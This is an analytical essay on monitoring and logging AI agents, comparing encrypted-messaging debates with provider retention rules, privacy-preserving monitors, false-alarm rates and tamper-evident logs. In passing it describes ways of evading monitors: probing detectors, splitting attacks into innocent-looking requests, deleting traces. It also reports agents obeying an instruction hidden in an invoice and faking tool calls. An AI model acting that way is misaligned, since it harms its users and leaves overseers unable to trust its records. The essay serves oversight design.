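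In December 2022, Apple dropped its plan to scan iCloud Photos for known child sexual abuse material. It explained why the following August in a letter to the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group that was about to campaign to revive the plan. Apple (2023) had concluded that it could not build the system without endangering users' security and privacy, and that scanning for one kind of content would create demand to scan for others. It also mentioned innocent parents on other platforms who had come under suspicion for pictures of their babies. Apple had meanwhile expanded a different feature, which detects nudity in messages to or from a child's phone and warns the child without revealing the pictures or the warning to Apple.

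### Britain and the EU in late 2026

Governments still make both demands. Apple's Advanced Data Protection feature keeps the keys to a user's iCloud data on the user's devices, so Apple cannot open the data. In February 2025, Apple withdrew the feature from British users after receiving a technical capability notice, which requires a company to maintain the ability to give the authorities access. The notice was secret, and for almost two years the British government refused to confirm that it existed.

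Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal recounts the dispute in its judgment (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. In October the *Financial Times* reported that Britain had issued another order in September. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first legal challenge because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026. On 19 November the tribunal publicly confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. Martin reports that the tribunal found this confirmation gave adversaries no information they could not get elsewhere. The tribunal has not yet considered whether the notice is lawful, and expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027.

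Whatever the tribunal decides, a demand for access to some suspects' data has already led Apple to remove a protection from everyone in the country. A provider of private inference could respond to a similar demand by withdrawing the service.

The European Commission's 2022 proposal, known as Chat Control, included scanning encrypted content, but negotiators have provisionally removed that part, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a digest by the anoni.net community. In July 2026 the EU adopted temporary rules under which companies may choose to scan unencrypted content (Euronews, *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028*, 2026).

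The negotiators still disagree about permanent rules. The European Parliament wants surveillance only of specific targets and with a judge's permission, which the Commission and the member states' governments reject, according to Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*. According to a leaked German diplomatic cable, summarised in a Chinese edition of the digest, *歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026), at least nine governments want companies to be free to search for known and new abuse images and for grooming. Spain's representative mentioned a Spanish organisation that had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok, and the Commission's representative complained that legal uncertainty keeps some companies from scanning throughout the EU.

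Nearly 600 scientists have urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026), a post by a prominent campaigner against the plan. Negotiators hoped to finish on 8 December, but important points were still unresolved six days earlier, according to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026). Even if the encryption exemption survives, it may not protect people who use agents, because it covers only end-to-end encrypted communications and an agent's provider can often read the content.

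### Metadata and user reports

Messaging companies kept fighting abuse after they lost access to message content, for example by looking at how accounts behave. Levy and Robinson describe a new account that contacts many apparent children, most of whom reject it. This may be grooming or ordinary spam, but the company can close the account quickly in either case.

Metadata is much less useful for catching the offender. A tip that a program flagged someone as suspicious, without message content to support it, will rarely give police enough to justify a search or an arrest. Companies also differ greatly in how much metadata they hold, and some hold almost none. Levy and Robinson therefore suggest a program on the child's phone that recognises grooming language, warns the child and encourages a report, but lets the child decide whether anyone else sees the conversation.

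User reports need no special access because the recipient can already read the message and can show it to someone else. For *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques* (2022), Riana Pfefferkorn, then a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, surveyed a group of online services that together have billions of users. More of these services used reporting tools than used either metadata analysis or automated content scanning. The services strongly agreed that scanning was the most useful way to find child abuse images, but considered it far less useful for other kinds of abuse. Pfefferkorn concludes that encryption hampers some kinds of anti-abuse work far more than others. The survey also found that reporting tools did not consistently cover the kinds of abuse users might encounter.

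These are the companies' own judgements of usefulness, not measured detection rates, and a company can only judge the abuse it knows about. Still, the pattern makes sense. A list of known images works because offenders share the same pictures repeatedly. Harassment and fraud have no comparable list, but their victims usually notice them.

### How message franking works

A user who reports a message could have invented it. If the platform cannot read messages, it needs some other way to tell. Facebook introduced a solution in 2016 for the encrypted conversations in Messenger, called message franking after the marks that a post office stamps on letters. It works as follows:

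1. The sender's app chooses a random number *r* and combines it with the message *m* to compute a short tag, *t = H(r, m)*. The function *H* makes it practically impossible to find another message and number with the same tag, or to learn the message from the tag.
2. The app encrypts *m* and *r* together for the recipient, and sends the result with the tag.
3. The platform cannot read the message, but it can see the tag. With a secret key *K* that only it holds, it computes a stamp, *s = H(K, t, sender, recipient, time)*, and passes everything on.
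4. The recipient's app decrypts *m* and *r*, computes the tag again, and rejects the message if the two tags differ.
5. To report the message, the recipient sends the platform *m*, *r*, the tag, the stamp and the delivery details. The platform repeats both calculations. If the results match, this sender sent this message to this recipient at this time.

The recipient cannot substitute a worse message, because it would not match the tag. If the sender uses a false tag to escape a later report, the recipient's app will reject the message. The platform learns nothing about the content of messages that nobody reports. But only the platform can check its stamp, so a recipient cannot use the stamp to convince a newspaper or a court without the platform's help.

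The details of franking have to be right. *Fast Message Franking* (2018), by Dodis, Grubbs and colleagues, showed that a sender could construct an image that the recipient would see but Facebook's reporting system would miss. Facebook fixed the flaw. More fundamentally, franking works only if the recipient wants to complain, so it would not help against the two oak merchants' price-fixing.

### What carries over to agents

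The warning about intruders applies at least as strongly to agents. Stored traces are a better target than most message archives because they can combine private correspondence with access to other services. The break-in at NEAR AI exposed stored histories more fully than live requests. Wiretap systems and agent logs both exist so that someone other than the participants can read the content, and that access has to remain available.

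The warning about expanding scope may be even stronger for AI agents. Apple's system would have needed fingerprints of political posters to search for them. A monitor built on a language model can look for almost anything described to it, so changing its target may require only a new sentence of instructions. A court can also find a new use for stored records without changing any software, as the copyright case against OpenAI showed.

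The arguments about client-side scanning can also apply to an agent on a remote server. Abelson and colleagues propose a test for unclear cases in which a system counts as the client if people are meant to treat it as a private space, whatever the technology. By this test, a monitor inside a TEE that reads a user's private work is client-side scanning, and their objection about scope applies in full. Their objection about adversaries who study the detector is weaker because the monitor stays on the server rather than on a billion phones, although an attacker can still try different requests and see which ones it blocks.

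### Where the comparison fails

The case for leaving messages alone assumes that the company in the middle only carries them. Nobody blames a telephone company for a threat that one customer makes to another. An AI provider, however, built one of the participants in the conversation. When the furniture maker's agent obeys a hidden line in an invoice, the provider's model has made the mistake, and other customers' agents may make the same one. The provider therefore has a duty to find out how its product fails, while a messaging company has no similar duty to examine its users' conversations. This duty justifies some access to evidence about the model's behaviour, but it does not establish that the provider must read everything the customer gave the agent. The provider also has a reason to hide its own faults.

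User reports are also less dependable for agents. In a conversation between people, the victim of abuse normally sees it. An agent may send private data to a thief without anyone reading the message, and a program that receives an abusive message may not report it. People outside the run do sometimes notice, as the real timber merchant did, and as the software maintainer did in AISI's incident, but they see only the part of the run that reached them. With franking, a provider could stamp the messages its agents send, so that a website owner who received a threat could show that it came from one of that provider's agents. The stamp would not reveal whose instructions the agent was following or what it had read beforehand.

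An agent could report wrongdoing when there is no one else to complain, but this would make every user's assistant a possible informer, the danger Green described.

The third difference is who counts as an outsider. Knodel and colleagues define a third party as anyone who is neither the sender nor an intended recipient. If Alice sends Bob a message, the platform that carries it is a third party. If Alice asks a cloud-based assistant about the weather, the company that offers the assistant is not a third party, because she addressed the question to its product. A provider that reads her question may break a promise or a law without breaking end-to-end encryption.

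A single run can contain both kinds of content. Suppose Alice asks an agent to find a time for dinner, and the agent reads Bob's encrypted messages to learn when he is free. The provider is a legitimate end for Alice's instruction but a third party for Bob's messages. Knodel and colleagues accept processing such messages on a server only if no third party can see or use them and they are used only for the user's own request. Because the guarantee of end-to-end encryption is so strict, these conditions also cover anything derived from the messages, such as a safety signal that says "possible fraud, high severity". A provider that receives such signals about Bob's messages would violate these conditions, even if no person read the messages.

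Some existing apps make small exceptions to end-to-end encryption, such as showing a preview of a linked web page, which may reveal the link to a third party. Knodel and colleagues still regard an app as end-to-end encrypted in current practice if the exceptions are strictly limited and each user can turn all of them off. A monitor would meet the second condition only if it were optional, and then the people with the most to hide would turn it off.

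Alice's consent does not fully solve this. She could legally show Bob's messages to anyone, which is how user reports work. But a report reveals a few messages after something has gone wrong, while consent to monitoring would cover everything that anyone sends her from then on. Bob would probably want to know that he was writing to Alice's agent as well as to Alice. Knodel and colleagues recommend that AI features in encrypted apps stay off until users choose them, and list consent by a whole group among the questions for companies to address.

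The messaging debates give strong reasons against a central store of readable traces, but they do not show that all monitoring of agents is illegitimate. Checks on what the provider's own model does may still be legitimate. These checks are difficult because what the model does often depends on what other people wrote.

### A model on the user's own computer

None of these checks applies when someone runs an open model, one whose files anyone can download, on their own hardware. No provider receives the prompts, and the user decides whether to keep a log. Knodel and colleagues consider local processing fully compatible with end-to-end encryption and the safest choice for messages. Ordinary devices can run only smaller models, but a criminal group can buy better hardware than most consumers have.

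If hosted services must keep logs, people with something to hide might move to local models. The two sides of the messaging debate made opposite predictions about a similar move. Levy and Robinson did not expect criminals to leave popular services simply because the authorities could gain access, given how widespread those services are. The *Open Letter to GCHQ* predicted that the few people the law was meant to catch would switch to other products, leaving everyone else with weaker security.

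Experience with messaging suggests that each side was right about different people. Some organised criminals, including drug dealers, moved to a specialist encrypted service called EncroChat. French and Dutch police eventually reached them by attacking that one service. They took over its update server and sent out an altered version that let them read the messages, as Abelson and colleagues recount. Less careful suspects stay with ordinary products, and some ask ChatGPT about their crimes.

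For AI, the best-documented case points the other way. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign used Claude Code even though Anthropic could detect and ban its accounts. The group apparently considered a better model worth that risk. This is weak evidence because Anthropic could discover only attackers who used Claude, not those who chose local models. A proper test would compare misuse, including misuse of local models, before and after a provider changed its retention rules, but nobody appears to have published one.

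There is also reason to expect less movement than in messaging. One encrypted messaging app works about as well as another, so people who switch have little to do beyond persuading their contacts to follow. Leaving the strongest hosted model may mean giving up some of the ability that made it useful for the crime. This deterrent weakens as local models improve, and it barely exists for simple tasks that don't require the best model, such as writing a convincing fake invoice.

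Suppose a fraudster uses a local agent to write to 5,000 accounts departments with an invoice like the one that fooled the furniture maker. There is no provider to ask for the trace, but the messages pass through email companies, which can notice thousands of similar attachments, and the money has to arrive in a bank account. Recipients can report the emails, as they could if a person had written them. If police identify the fraudster, they can search the computer. Blaze pointed out that with encrypted telephones, too, readable content almost always exists on somebody's machine, so encryption prevents mass interception much better than it prevents a targeted search. A careful fraudster will have turned logging off, so the prompts and the model's reasoning will be lost, but evidence of the fraud itself will remain.

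Whether local models defeat a logging rule therefore depends on the rule's purpose. A rule aimed at deliberate crime will mostly catch people who are careless or who need the strongest models. Logging is much more useful for accidents and attacks on the agent's own user. The furniture maker doesn't want to avoid a log that would explain its missing $38,400, and it could keep one just as well if the model ran on a computer in its own office.

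## Automated monitoring without human readers

The furniture maker could run a small model in its own office, but the strongest models run on machines that their providers or large cloud companies control. The providers set the terms, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed publicly about whether those terms had to include keeping customers' data. By September both were promising a similar compromise, in which software reads the content instead of the provider's staff.

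### From a 30-day rule to customer-held records

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule took effect on 9 June 2026 and first covered the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It changed nothing for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept, but organisations with zero data retention (ZDR) had to turn retention on before they could use the new models. Anthropic says that by default none of its staff can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled path, for example when an automated system flags possible harm, and a tamper-proof log records each access. For customers who use the models through Amazon, the reviewers may be Amazon's instead. According to HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, a copy of Amazon's announcement, Amazon keeps the data for human safety review inside its own cloud and does not have to share it with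 Anthropic.

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5 on these terms. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles it keeps secret, also declined to run its verified tests, because Anthropic would have stored the questions. In an August risk report that Axios quotes, Anthropic had predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow, but called retention essential for catching sophisticated attacks spread over several requests.

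OpenAI did not follow. On 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing, which would look for patterns across a customer's interactions while keeping the promise of zero data retention (ZDR). Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks in one conversation about a weakness in a company's software, and later asks in another about remote access and which security tools can detect it. OpenAI's existing checks for ZDR customers judge each exchange separately and could miss the connection. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* relays a report that Microsoft and Databricks were among the first testers. It also notes that the *Wall Street Journal* saw the preview as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers.

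News that Anthropic would soften its rule leaked a day later. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published on 1 September, describes Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), a system the company designed with more than 100 customers, including the largest American banks. EFS lets a customer keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account. As the technology news site The Stack reported, customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, but they choose where. The title of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* is therefore misleading.

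Both companies have since made progress, but neither has finished. OpenAI planned to begin its rollout and publish a technical paper in September. The paper was out by November, according to Miller's account of private inference, and OpenAI's developer documentation now provides for encrypted logs that no human reviews unless the law requires it. Bonifacic (2026) reported on 23 November, in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, that Anthropic's enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. At about the same time, Anthropic's help page with the current rules, *Covered Models*, still described EFS as arriving in phases, so some customers probably have it while others wait.

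Eligible customers who wait can ask for a temporary exemption that lets them use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications. On Amazon's cloud, the exemption lasts until 31 December 2026. Anthropic has therefore let selected customers go for several months without the retention it called essential in August. The added risk may be small, because Anthropic's real-time classifiers still check these customers' requests and most of the customers are established companies. If so, the case for retention was always stronger for unknown customers than for companies such as banks.

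### The three designs side by side

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes Scott DePasquale, who heads a security group for large American banks, on what eight of its members wanted settled: who would hold the data and the keys, what automated review could access, and when a person might look. The table also covers what happens to an alert and how a customer can contest it.

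| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the content sits | With Anthropic or the cloud company | With the customer, or encrypted at OpenAI | In the customer's cloud account, if it chooses |
| Who holds the keys | Whoever stores the data, unless an eligible customer adds its own key | The customer | The customer, if it chooses |
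| Where the analysis runs | In the automated systems of Anthropic or the cloud company | Unspecified in the August preview | Unspecified in the September announcement |
| What leaves the monitor | Flagged conversations, which approved reviewers can open | A category and a severity for OpenAI, and a full alert for the customer | A flag for the customer |
| Who reviews an alert | Approved staff at Anthropic or the cloud company | The customer. OpenAI decides on enforcement from the signal | The customer's staff, if it chooses fully automated monitoring |
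| How a customer can appeal | Not covered in the retention rules | By choosing to share content with OpenAI | Not covered in the announcement |
| Remaining exceptions | Flagged content and legal orders | Suspected child abuse images, which OpenAI keeps for manual review | Not covered in the announcement |

EFS consists of three options that a customer turns on separately: its own storage, its own keys, and monitoring with no human reviewer at Anthropic. A company could move its logs into its own cloud account but still let Anthropic's reviewers open what the monitor flags. Anyone told that a supplier "uses EFS" would therefore still need to ask which options it turned on.

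The exception for child abuse images is old and well defined. Between January and June 2026, about 85% of Anthropic's child safety reports (12,614) came from matching files on its own services against a fixed list of known images. Another 2,018 came from a program that detects new images, and 193 concerned grooming, trafficking and similar threats to children. No such list exists for cyberattacks or weapons research, where a program has to infer what someone is trying to do.

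### Staff who cannot look and systems that can

OpenAI says its personnel cannot open the content under Private Safety Processing, and Anthropic says EFS needs no review by its employees. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that neither statement rules out the company's systems reading the content. Wherever the customer stores a conversation, software has to unlock it before searching it for signs of an attack.

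Suppose a bank keeps its agents' traces in its own cloud account, under its own key. The provider's monitor could read them in several ways, and the bank's privacy would differ in each:

- **On the provider's ordinary servers.** The bank lets the monitor fetch and decrypt the traces. Company policy may forbid staff to look, but the readable text is briefly on a machine that the provider controls. An engineer who changed the software could copy it, and so could an intruder.
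- **On the bank's servers.** The provider supplies a program, and the bank runs it. The text never leaves, as long as the program sends out nothing except alerts, which the bank can check by watching its network. But the bank also gets a copy of the detector, and a dishonest customer could study it to learn what it misses.
- **In a trusted execution environment (TEE).** The bank releases its key only to code that an attestation has identified. The provider's staff cannot read the traces, and the bank cannot take the detector apart. Both have to trust the chip maker and whoever reviewed the code.

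The provider could fairly claim in only the last two cases that its systems, as well as its staff, do not see the content. Even then, a program the provider wrote reads all of it and selects what to report.

The companies have hinted at which approach they intend. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic described the monitoring under EFS as "done via automated systems we provide to you", which could mean a program on the customer's machines or a service that Anthropic runs. Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, gave a talk called *Improving Safety with Privacy*. Its abstract names confidential computing and remote attestation among the technologies that could support safeguards without routine human access, so OpenAI is at least considering TEEs. The abstract also lists trust boundaries, appeals, incidents and software updates as challenges.

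In early September neither company had explained how its software would read data that the company itself could not. Neither had published an independent audit or its criteria for calling something a cyberattack or unsafe. Anthropic had released a technical paper on its June rule but few details about EFS. OpenAI's later paper describes a design that outsiders can criticise. They would also need an attestation to confirm that the running service follows that design, and OpenAI does not yet offer one.

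Another gap is memory. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, who observes that no system can detect behaviour over time unless it remembers something from earlier. A single customer's stored traces can serve as that memory. Comparing customers is harder, because either something derived from the content has to leave each customer's storage or one monitor has to be able to read every customer's storage.

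Reporting only a category and a severity would not be enough to detect activity coordinated across customers. If twelve customers' monitors each reported "possible fraud, medium severity", OpenAI could not tell that the same bank account number appeared in all twelve mailboxes. Both companies say they want to detect activity coordinated across accounts, but neither announcement makes clear whether this includes different customers' accounts.

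### Ninety-nine true alerts and ten thousand false ones

A monitor that nobody can check has to be extremely accurate, because serious misuse is rare. In a hypothetical month with 10 million agent sessions, 1 in 100,000 is seriously harmful. The monitor catches 99% of the harmful sessions and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the rest.

There are 100 harmful sessions, and 99 of them produce an alert. The other 9,999,900 sessions produce about 10,000 alerts (9,999,900 × 0.001). The share of alerts that are right is therefore

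99 ÷ (99 + 10,000) ≈ 1%.

Catching the one harmful session the monitor missed would hardly change this figure. For half of the alerts to be correct, the provider would have to cut false alarms a hundredfold, to about 1 in 100,000 harmless sessions.

Human reviewers could handle this many alerts if they had access to the content. At ten minutes each, 10,099 alerts would take about 1,680 hours, or a month's work for ten or eleven reviewers. But these designs keep the provider's reviewers from seeing the content, so someone or something else has to clear the false alarms.

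The customer's own staff are the most promising candidates to review alerts. Anthropic accepts that a person is still useful for confirming real misuse and dismissing mistakes, and reports that many customers wanted their own staff to do this. Law firms and drug companies already have staff who are allowed to see privileged or confidential material. Customers also know things that a provider does not, such as whether they authorised a test of their own defences. If the 10,099 alerts came from 2,000 customers, each would have about five to check in a month, on average.

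A second program could read the flagged sessions in the same protected place as the first. If it dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the true ones, about 94 true alerts and 100 false ones would remain, so nearly half would be right. This calculation assumes that the two programs make different mistakes. But different models will often mistake the same sessions for attacks, especially sessions from a security company that attacks systems with their owners' permission.

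The provider can also consider facts other than content, such as the account's age, how its owner pays and how often it has triggered alerts. Repeated alerts are informative about most customers, but much less so about the security company, which would trigger them every working day.

Finally, the provider can act on the alert alone. OpenAI says it can use the signal to decide whether enforcement is necessary. If it suspended every flagged session in the hypothetical month, it would interrupt about 100 harmless sessions for each harmful one. A customer who objected could show OpenAI the content, but would then lose the privacy it was paying for because of a false alarm. A law firm might not be free to disclose the content at all. Only the customer can appeal, so an employee whose agent stopped working would depend on the employer to do it.

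The harm from false alerts depends on how the provider responds to them. If 99 alerts in 100 are wrong, an hour's delay while the customer's security team checks is tolerable, but closing the account or calling the police is not. A provider that cannot see content should therefore reserve its most severe responses for accounts about which it has other evidence.

### When the customer is the wrongdoer

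Sending alerts to the customer makes the most sense when the customer is the victim. A commentary by ai.rud.is (2026) on Anthropic's August risk report describes this as the more grounded argument for retention. Thieves had used stolen accounts or access keys to attack customers' own systems and employees, and Anthropic caught several of them only by comparing requests. A thief with the furniture maker's key might send requests that each look like office work, but send them at 3 a.m. and for every mailbox in the company. The furniture maker would want to know, as would a bank whose employee misuses an agent against the bank's wishes.

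Suppose a firm of six people opens an account, claims to be a security consultancy, and sets its agents to break into hospitals' computers. The espionage group of 2025 made a similar claim to Claude. If the firm had EFS, the flags would go to the people committing the crime, who would keep changing their methods until the flags stopped. They would also control the storage and could delete the traces before anyone asked for them.

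Anthropic has some protection against this. It offers EFS only to eligible organisations, and a six-person firm with no history might not qualify. Anthropic says that its classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to all traffic under the temporary zero-retention arrangement, and that it may withdraw the arrangement in response to misuse. But the espionage group evaded checks on individual requests by splitting its attack into innocent-looking pieces. According to the September announcement, EFS flags go "directly to the customer", but the announcement doesn't specify whether Anthropic also receives a copy. Without one, Anthropic could not use the new monitoring against a customer who ignored the flags.

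OpenAI's design handles the false consultancy better, because OpenAI receives the category and severity regardless of what the customer does. OpenAI could close the account after several severe alerts without reading any content. But it could not warn the hospitals, because an alert that says only "cyberattack, high severity" does not identify them. Anthropic needed content to identify and notify the espionage group's targets.

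Gogia similarly thinks Anthropic's retention rule was meant to give the company enough content to investigate a case, whereas OpenAI would keep the alert and leave the investigation to the customer. He adds that under zero retention the forensic work still has to be done, but by the customer. That is reasonable for a bank, which can afford investigators and wants the truth, but it would leave the false consultancy to investigate itself.

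The provider could reduce the damage in two ways. Its machines process every request, so it could store a fingerprint of each one and later detect whether a customer had deleted or altered a trace. This would reveal the tampering but not restore the trace. The provider could also add detail to the alert, such as the target's internet address, so that someone could warn a hospital, for example. But that address can be confidential too, and an alert detailed enough to guide an investigation starts to resemble the content it was supposed to replace.

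A workable policy would match the monitoring design to the customer. A bank has regulators, auditors and a reputation to lose, so it can reasonably hold its own records and review its own alerts. A new account without those safeguards presents a stronger case for having someone else hold a copy of its records. The companies' eligibility rules already make a similar distinction, which leaves smaller users with less privacy. Axios notes that OpenAI's zero-retention controls do not cover its Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans, and that Anthropic keeps consumers' conversations. So a person who asks an agent about an illness gets less protection from the provider than a bank that asks one to summarise a contract.

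### What could widen the search

Anthropic says that EFS examines a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials. The word "including" means that EFS may also look for other kinds of misuse. OpenAI calls its signal narrowly defined, but its August preview did not list the categories.

The published limits can also change with little announcement. In the June version of *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, Anthropic gave "trust and safety purposes" as its reason for keeping data. In a later version, the reason is "to support our safety work". The two phrases may mean the same thing, and nothing suggests that Anthropic has used the data for anything else. But a customer who relied on the first wording would have had to reread a help page to notice the change.

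Customers have some power to resist. Their refusals helped change Anthropic's rule in less than three months, faster than most regulators act. But they objected to Anthropic holding the data and generally accepted the monitoring itself. If a provider added a monitoring category aimed at journalists' sources, for example, a customer such as a bank might see no reason to object.

Because customers receive the alerts, they could also notice a new kind of alert. This is an advantage over a system that reports in secret. Customers would not notice a new category if it matched nothing in their traffic, or if a government ordered the provider to look for something and tell only the authorities.

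Attestation could make such changes visible by giving each version of the monitor its own fingerprint. For a monitor built on a language model, the fingerprint would have to cover the model's instructions as well as the program. Publishing the instructions would help attackers evade the monitor, so an outside auditor might have to read each version in confidence. The auditor would also have to work fast, because the provider will want to update its monitor the same day a new attack appears. A rule that allowed emergency updates without review would let the provider bypass the auditor.

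This monitoring closely resembles client-side scanning, but Apple's plan for photos was more narrowly limited because it used a fixed list of images and a threshold of matches. Neither AI company's announcement includes a comparable threshold. However, Apple's reviewers would eventually have looked at the pictures, while Private Safety Processing prevents OpenAI's staff from seeing even flagged content, except suspected child abuse images.

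Businesses choose to adopt these systems, which answers part of the objection to scanning everyone's phone, but their employees and the people who write to them have not chosen them. Anthropic reports that companies have long monitored staff for insider threats and now want help to do the same with agents. An employer who receives alerts about data theft might next ask for alerts about staff who are looking for other jobs. A design that keeps the provider out does not prevent this, and it may make such requests more likely because it sends the employer a copy of every flag.

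### Monitoring the models instead of the users

Moxie Marlinspike, whose chatbot Confer hides conversations from its own operator, rejects this kind of monitoring altogether. In November 2026, according to Constantin, he objected that the effort to detect AI misuse is building "a machinery of mass surveillance". He wants companies to monitor their models rather than the people who use them.

Removing human readers does not answer this objection. A program would still examine every conversation and could report it, so a user who knows this may avoid asking a question even if no person would see it. The program is also much cheaper than human readers, so a company can apply it to everyone.

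Before Marlinspike spoke, the companies had already argued that technical limits on access can protect users while software compares their interactions. Tetali disputes the assumption that safety requires broad visibility into users' data, and argues that encryption and attestation give stronger guarantees than a policy can. This argument is a good answer to the fear that employees will read private conversations. Whether it answers Marlinspike depends on who controls what the software looks for, which the companies have explained least.

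Monitoring the models works well when the model is at fault. The break-in at Hugging Face and the attack on a software project during AISI's exercise both began in tests, where no customer's data was at stake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company extended its offline monitoring, which now covers most of its own staff's use of its strongest agents. A company that finds and fixes a fault this way protects every customer without reading any customer's data. This monitoring can still miss faults that appear only in real use.

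Human misuse is different, because the model may be doing its job properly. In a September report on cases from December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic (2026) argues that the greater danger from AI in cyberattacks is that it lets attackers work faster, on more targets and with fewer people, at every stage of an attack, rather than that it invents new ways to break in. For the model, sorting stolen files for a thief looks much like sorting a company's own files, so a monitor that looks only for misbehaving models would have nothing to flag.

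A model could refuse harmful requests itself, without recording or reporting them. Providers already train models to do this, and it fits Marlinspike's position well. Its weakness is that a model in one session has no access to what the same person asked in another. Giving it access would require the stored history that ZDR customers want to avoid, though the user's own device could hold the history.

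The September cases are good evidence that people misuse AI and that a provider can catch some of them under its ordinary rules. They do not prove that Anthropic was right about retention, because they all involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, to which the 30-day rule does not apply. The absence of cases on the newer models could mean that the added safeguards work, that criminals had barely started to use models released in June, or that nobody has found the misuse yet.

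Marlinspike's alternative therefore means leaving most human misuse for others to catch. This may be acceptable for fraud, because victims complain and banks keep records. It is much riskier when someone spends weeks collecting the steps to make a dangerous pathogen, since there may be no victim or bank record until it is too late. The main defences would then be the model's refusals and the checks on each request. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic described those defences on Fable 5 as "not yet highly robust" against people who try to get around them.

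## Logs that can be checked now and opened later

When those defences fail, someone has to find out what the agent did, but a customer may hold the only full record and could have edited it. A sealed log is an encrypted record that outsiders can check for tampering at any time but can open only under conditions set in advance. It would expose any edit by the customer without giving the provider a readable copy.

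### Fixing a record without showing it

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, called a hash. SHA-256, a common one, produces 32 bytes whether the file is one word or a trace of a million tokens. The program fingerprints in attestations are also hashes. Changing a single comma in a file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. If the furniture maker sends its provider the hash of each trace on the day of the run, it can't later pass off an edited trace as the original, because the hashes would differ.

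A hash normally reveals nothing useful about the file, but a short entry can sometimes be guessed from its hash. Someone who knows that an entry is a payment in whole dollars, up to $50,000, can hash all 50,000 possibilities and see which one matches. To prevent this, the furniture maker can hash the entry together with a long random number that it keeps secret until it opens the entry. The result, called a commitment, hides the entry but prevents the furniture maker from changing it later without detection. The tag in message franking is also a commitment.

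Separate commitments would still let someone drop an entry or change the order. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the one before it. Altering entry 40 changes its hash, which then no longer matches the copy in entry 41, so a forger has to rewrite every later entry as well. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for sealing agents' runs, traces the method to Haber and Stornetta, who used it to time-stamp documents.

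In 1999 Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey addressed the harder case of a log on a computer that an intruder may take over. The computer starts with a secret key, and a safer machine keeps a copy. The computer stamps each entry with the current key, hashes that key to get the next one, and erases the old one. An intruder who breaks in at noon finds only the noon key. Since nobody can run the hash backwards, the intruder can't forge the morning's stamps, but can forge entries from noon onwards.

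### One entry among a million

Checking an entry in a hash chain against the latest hash means working through every entry in between. A Merkle tree makes this much faster. It hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and so on until a single hash, the root, covers the whole log. To prove that entry 3 is in a log of eight entries, the log's keeper supplies three hashes, and the person checking does the following:

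1. Hash entry 3.
2. Combine the result with the hash of entry 4, and hash the pair.
3. Combine that with the hash covering entries 1 and 2, and hash again.
4. Combine that with the hash covering entries 5 to 8, and hash again.
5. Compare the result with the root that the keeper published earlier.

Doubling the log adds only one hash to this inclusion proof. For a log of a million entries, the proof contains 20 hashes (640 bytes), because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. The person checking sees none of the other entries.

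Crosby and Wallach developed trees that also prove consistency, meaning that today's log contains all of yesterday's log unchanged. *Right to History* (2026), which proposes a log of this kind for agents, reports that Crosby and Wallach's design needs only 3 kilobytes of proof for 80 million events. The best-known use is Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs that record the certificates by which browsers recognise websites. A site's owner can search these logs for a certificate that someone has issued to an impostor. Agents' logs can use the same structure, but outsiders can't search them for false entries because the contents are private.

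### False and missing entries

These methods prove that nobody altered or removed an entry after the log's keeper published a hash covering it. They don't prove that the entry was true, or that the log contains everything the agent did. Some of OpenAI's agents faked tool calls during the July incident, and a hash chain would have preserved them unchanged.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a sealed log for agents that is not meant to be complete. If an agent acts through a channel that the recorder doesn't cover, the log shows no gap. The paper suggests passing all tool calls through a program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), so that an attestation would show that the recorder was running. The paper does not implement this design, which would still be vulnerable to flaws in the TEE.

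True entries can also mislead if someone chooses which ones to show. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to prove that an output came from a particular agent, even when the company hosting the agent is dishonest. That company can still suppress or delay outputs, or disclose only the ones it likes. Records kept by someone else help reveal what is missing. For example, a payment at 9:16 that appears in the bank's log but not in the furniture maker's shows that the furniture maker's log is incomplete.

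### A flight recorder for agents

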